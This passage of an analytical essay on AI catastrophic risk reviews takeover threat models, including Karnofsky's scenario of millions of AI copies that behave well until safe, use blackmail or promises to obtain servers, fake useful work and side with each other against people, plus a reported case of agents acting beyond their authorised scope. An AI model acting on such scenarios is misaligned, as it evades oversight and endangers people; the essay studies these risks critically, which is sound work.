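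Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. These percentages represent only about four and five people, so the result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to nearly tripling it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without AI. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

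So AI that could answer difficult written questions about biology gave beginners at most a modest advantage in the laboratory. The obstacle may have been the beginners themselves, who had to know what to ask and then do the work by hand. An expert or a laboratory run by robots might benefit much more. The models were also from mid-2025, and nobody has published a similar trial with the far stronger models of 2026. The trial is good evidence that knowing biology isn't the same as being able to do laboratory work, but we can't infer much from it about what an AI could do next year.

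Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026.

The first gap might arise because coding is only part of the work. If it had been about 36%, making coding 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before would raise releases by 30%. Developers still have to decide what to build, check it and agree to release it, though AI could eventually speed up those steps too. The gap between releases and downloads is harder to close because users have limited time for new programs, however good the programs are and however fast they arrive. Much of what people call power is also in limited supply. For example, an AI can write a hundred excellent party manifestos, but this doesn't increase the number of votes available.

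### Where does extra intelligence pay?

The results differ depending on what obstacles lie between a good idea and its effect. There are few on a computer network, where an AI attacker and its target are both software and the attacker learns within seconds whether a command worked. Mathematics is similar, which is why AI has advanced so quickly there. In both fields, returns to intelligence look high and show no sign of levelling off at the ability of the best people.

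For now, physical constraints seem to block the gains from more intelligence in work that requires manual labor, equipment or living cells. Better robots and automated laboratories would remove part of that barrier, and a patient AI could also hire people to do the work. Persuasion is an intermediate case. AI already persuades willing listeners better than experts do in short conversations, but further general intelligence seems to add little, and nobody has measured how well AI persuades people over months while friends and rival advisers argue the other side. The gains look lowest where success depends on many people's consent or on events years away.

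This pattern makes a catastrophe caused by sabotage more plausible than one in which an AI gains control of every government through persuasion. If physical capacity is the bottleneck, the people who control laboratories, factories and weapons also have some influence over the outcome, because they can guard them. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, treat the superintelligence's victory as almost inevitable. But those facilities and weapons run on software, and an AI that is very good at breaking into computers may be able to use them without permission.

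All four studies tested systems that are below or near the best human level at most things, over periods from minutes to a few months, with people who weren't seriously resisting. None of them measured whether a system could gain power, keep it and use it to gain more while governments tried to stop it. That experiment would be too dangerous with a capable system and uninformative with a weak one. Sceptics can fairly say that nobody has demonstrated the step from intelligence to decisive power. But their evidence comes from ordinary people using AI tools and from differences among people, whose brains are all roughly the same size and speed, so it can't show what would happen far outside that range.

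## Could AI be dangerous without being much cleverer than people?

AI could be dangerous even if the sceptics are right that a machine far cleverer than any person would gain little power from its intelligence. The danger could come from very many human-level systems working together, from people gradually handing AI the running of the world, or from somebody using it to build a weapon. None of these scenarios needs superintelligence, but each has its own requirements for data, compute and the usefulness of intelligence.

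### How many copies?

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, use the word *supernumerosity* for the danger posed by large numbers of AIs. Software is easy to copy, so the population of capable AIs could grow quickly, and if the copies cooperated they might seize a great deal of power. They credit the idea to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. His essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, imagines a system in about 2036 that can do whatever a remote worker can do, and nothing more.

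Karnofsky assumes that training this system takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The compute used for training could then run a single copy for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years,

or 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and look for ways to fit more copies onto it.

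The table shows how many copies of an AI model could run for a year on the compute used to train it. That number depends entirely on the two assumed figures.

| Training compute (FLOP) | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per copy | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 160,000 | 16,000 | 160 |
| 2 × 10²⁹ (Epoch AI's forecast for 2030) | 63 million | 6.3 million | 63,000 |
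| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky) | 320 million | 32 million | 320,000 |

The second and third figures for the compute needed to run each AI worker are Carlsmith's central and highest estimates for matching a brain. At the highest estimate, even the compute used for Karnofsky's enormous training run could run only about as many AI workers as one very large company has employees.

For a language model, the number of copies also depends on the amount of training data. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, so the compute used to train a model can generate about three times as many tokens as it was trained on, whatever the model's size. Suppose a copy doing one person's job needs 100 tokens a second, most of them for reasoning that nobody reads. The compute used to train Llama could then run about 15,000 copies for a year. Training on all 300 trillion tokens of usable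 human text would raise this number to about 285,000.

To get 300 million copies this way, developers would need about 300 quadrillion training tokens, a thousand times the usable human text. Karnofsky's figure therefore assumes that developers find another use for training compute, such as reinforcement learning. If they instead train bigger models on the same text, each copy takes more compute to run and the number of copies stays the same.

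This limits only the starting population, because a company can run its model on more chips than it used for training. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per copy, today's largest data centre could already run about 11 million copies, but we don't have software that can do a person's job.

### What could they do over the internet?

Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that we couldn't rely on unplugging the servers, because the AIs would behave well until they had somewhere safe to operate. To get such a place, they might use promises or blackmail to make people rent servers and buy property for them, or they might fake useful work on a company's own machines. He compares this to a revolution, in which most people hold back until they see a real chance of winning.

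He also responds to the idea that many companies and governments, each with their own AIs, would keep one another in check. He argues that it doesn't matter who owns the AIs if they all side with each other against people.

That is a large assumption, and he makes it openly, leaving the question of motive for later essays. Some cooperation has already happened. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents acted together outside their authorised scope. Copies of one model may cooperate easily because they have the same goals, but they also have the same weaknesses, so a method that reliably catches one copy plotting should catch the others. Systems from rival developers may have different goals, and some might do better by siding with people.

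Large numbers also don't remove the obstacles that make intelligence less useful. A hundred million remote workers can't make cells divide faster, and they would all have to wait for the same laboratories. Cappelen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by imagining millions of human-level AIs that people have already put in control of much of the economy and many weapons. In that example, the AIs' position matters at least as much as their number. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini list people voluntarily handing over control as a separate way for AI to gain power, and mention armies that let AI control their drones.

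### Losing control without a takeover

People might also hand over so much control to AI that it would not need to seize any. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot work without people. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given even autocrats a reason to educate their people and keep them reasonably content.

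If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, that reason would disappear. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little to fear from a strike. Culture would lose a safeguard too. In the past, an ideology that destroyed its believers tended to die with them, but AI systems could go on spreading it.

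Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between *relative* and *absolute* disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of what happens. Suppose people direct 95% of the economy and AI systems direct 5%. If the human part grows by 2% a year and the AI part by 10%, then after fifty years people are 2.7 times as rich but direct only 30% of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford to live.

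Kulveit and colleagues think people might notice the danger and still fail to stop it, because power in one area can be used to gain power in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. The researchers say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, and that making each AI obey its designers wouldn't be enough.

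In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that this account includes only the feedback that makes things worse. It depicts a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which he thinks history makes unlikely. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so the prospect of losing control could set off political movements and conflict long before AI could run a country.

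This is a good objection to treating the slide as the default. But opposition has to succeed while people still have something to withhold. A general strike would achieve very little in a country where people no longer did the work. Jedlička also claims only that the conflict would make more futures possible, not that it would end well.

Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments can also get their income from something other than their citizens' work. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can outlast a government's dependence on taxpayers. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, so it can't show what would happen in a state that didn't need its citizens' work.

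The gradual version doesn't require AI to be cleverer than people at anything in particular. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the level of AI competency behind this kind of risk only as "variable". Weak AI would not be enough, though, because the argument needs AI to outcompete people at almost everything, including the many jobs whose results no program can check. This makes it more vulnerable to a shortage of data than the other versions. People would still be indispensable if AI excelled at mathematics and programming but couldn't manage a hospital.

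For the same reason, rising wages may not be very reassuring. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first because the remaining human tasks become more valuable, then collapse before AI can do everything. Workers would therefore be doing well shortly before they lost their bargaining power.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), Adam Bales describes a version that doesn't need AI to replace nearly everyone. He assumes that no single government or company dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI has limitless ambitions. In his scenario, several lesser harms, such as disinformation, unemployment, cyberattacks and the spread of weapons, make one another worse until civilisation collapses for good or a permanent dictatorship takes over. He aims to show only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately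 leaves out the ways AI might help. Jedlička's objection applies here too, since one disaster can also make governments better prepared for the next.

### Helping people to do harm

In both of those versions, people lose control of AI or of the world they run with it. People could also cause a catastrophe by misusing AI that they do control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists such misuse as one of the two broad dangers that worry experts. AI is more useful to a terrorist if it does what its user wants, so progress towards that could increase this risk unless developers also make it refuse some users.

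To be dangerous, an AI only has to help a group that wants to cause mass harm overcome whatever is stopping it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a belief in a coming apocalypse. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo, but it had grown a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have caught the disease. A competent adviser might have spotted the mistake.

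The danger depends on how many groups AI helps. Suppose ten groups are able to cause a global disaster, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so in any year. The chance of at least one disaster in a decade is about 1%. If AI gives a thousand more groups the same ability, the chance rises to about 63%, even though the worst possible weapon is no more destructive than before. These figures are invented, and the newcomers might be less willing or able than the original ten. But the calculation shows why an AI that merely matches an ordinary expert could matter a great deal if anyone can consult it.

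There is some evidence that people seek AI's help with dangerous biology. According to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for help with a proposal to make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. Such research can also lead to better vaccines, so the request doesn't prove bad intentions. And as the laboratory trial with beginners showed, people who get advice from AI don't necessarily succeed in carrying it out.

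Defenders also have access to AI. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report on RAND exercises about an AI-assisted virus, proposes that governments monitor the spread of dangerous capabilities and improve their biological surveillance and early warning. Those measures could shorten an outbreak regardless of who caused it.

Misuse requires the least data and compute. One copy of one model might be enough, and it needs to be useful in only one dangerous field. Even if AI progress plateaued tomorrow, the risk from existing models would remain. Cappelen and colleagues note, though, that if AI only slightly strengthens a group that was already very powerful, we might say that the group destroyed humanity and that AI was incidental.

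### What RAND could and couldn't rule out

Most of these arguments go no further than people losing to AI. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes a study he led at RAND, the American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, of whether AI could kill everyone. His team set aside whether AI would want to, and started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tested this against nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the atmosphere.

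The team found no plausible way for nuclear war to cause extinction. If AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the result would be the worst catastrophe in history, but people are too numerous and too spread out for it to kill everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

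The team couldn't rule out extinction by disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But he thinks a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality. The difficulty would then be reaching communities that had cut themselves off. The species' survival would depend less on how many people were left than on where they were. If the disease reached everywhere, 800,000 survivors would mean about a hundred in a city of a million and usually nobody in a village of 500. An island of 2,000 people that it never reached would be in a far better position.

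Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. The RAND team concluded that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic produced each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report calls this "a true extinction threat" but acknowledges it is unclear how AI would help bring it about.

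In every case the AI would need to have human extinction as its aim, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people or hide from them for long enough, and keep running without human help. Today's AI depends on people to maintain power stations and data centres, so a plague that killed enough of them would also shut down the AI before it could hunt for survivors. To avoid this, it would need capable robots, and it would have to prepare while people had time to notice and respond.

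The study is a good reason to doubt stories in which a clever enough plan is all it takes. But it tested three methods mostly one at a time, and The Sociable quotes its warning that a capable attacker might combine them. A disease wouldn't need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the survivors, and the few people left might not withstand the next natural disaster. The finding on nuclear war also doesn't mean that AI couldn't start one. RAND thought current safeguards would prevent that, but Gulf News reports that RAND thinks this could change if governments bring AI into decisions about nuclear weapons.

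The study considered only extinction, which is a more basic limitation. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that AI might take control first and then cause extinction as slowly as it liked, because people who had permanently lost power could no longer use that time to respond. This is right if AI has already taken control, but much of what the sceptics dispute is how hard taking control would be.

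### What is left if intelligence brings little power?

| Version | Data | Compute | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large numbers | Enough to reach human level at most remote work | Cheap enough to run many millions of copies | About that of a skilled person |
| Gradual loss of control | Enough for nearly every job, including those no program can check | Cheaper than the wages it replaces | Greater than people's across almost the whole economy |
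| Misuse | Enough for one dangerous field | Little | Enough to get a group past its main obstacle |

The strength of the argument from numbers depends on why intelligence brings little power. If the reason is that a brilliant plan is hardly better than a good one, millions of competent planners could still be formidable. But if the reason is that laboratories and factories are slow, or that nobody can predict politics, extra copies of an AI face the same limits as extra intelligence. The copies would then threaten humanity mainly where people had already given AI control of machines and weapons.

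The argument from misuse barely depends on AI being much cleverer than people, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A terrorist group can supply the goal and physical labour that an AI lacks, and might kill millions or even billions of people. It would struggle to reach every isolated community afterwards, and making hundreds of millions of tonnes of gases would require the industry of a large country. RAND's findings suggest that most misuse would be catastrophic but not existential, unless civilisation never recovered or the attacker was a state that used AI to make its own rule permanent.

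Gradual loss of control depends least on AI being better than the best human minds, and its worst outcomes are clearly existential. It also provides some of what RAND thought an AI would need to cause extinction, because an economy that runs without human workers can maintain its own power stations. But it doesn't give an AI the aim of causing extinction, and people might survive but be poor and ignored, or comfortable and powerless.

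If people permanently lost their say in humanity's future but kept their homes, friends and hobbies, that would be an existential catastrophe under the definition used here, though not under Cappelen and colleagues' narrower one. If returns to intelligence are weak, much of the remaining existential risk may be of this kind, so the choice of definition could change someone's estimate of the risk more than any new fact about chips or data.
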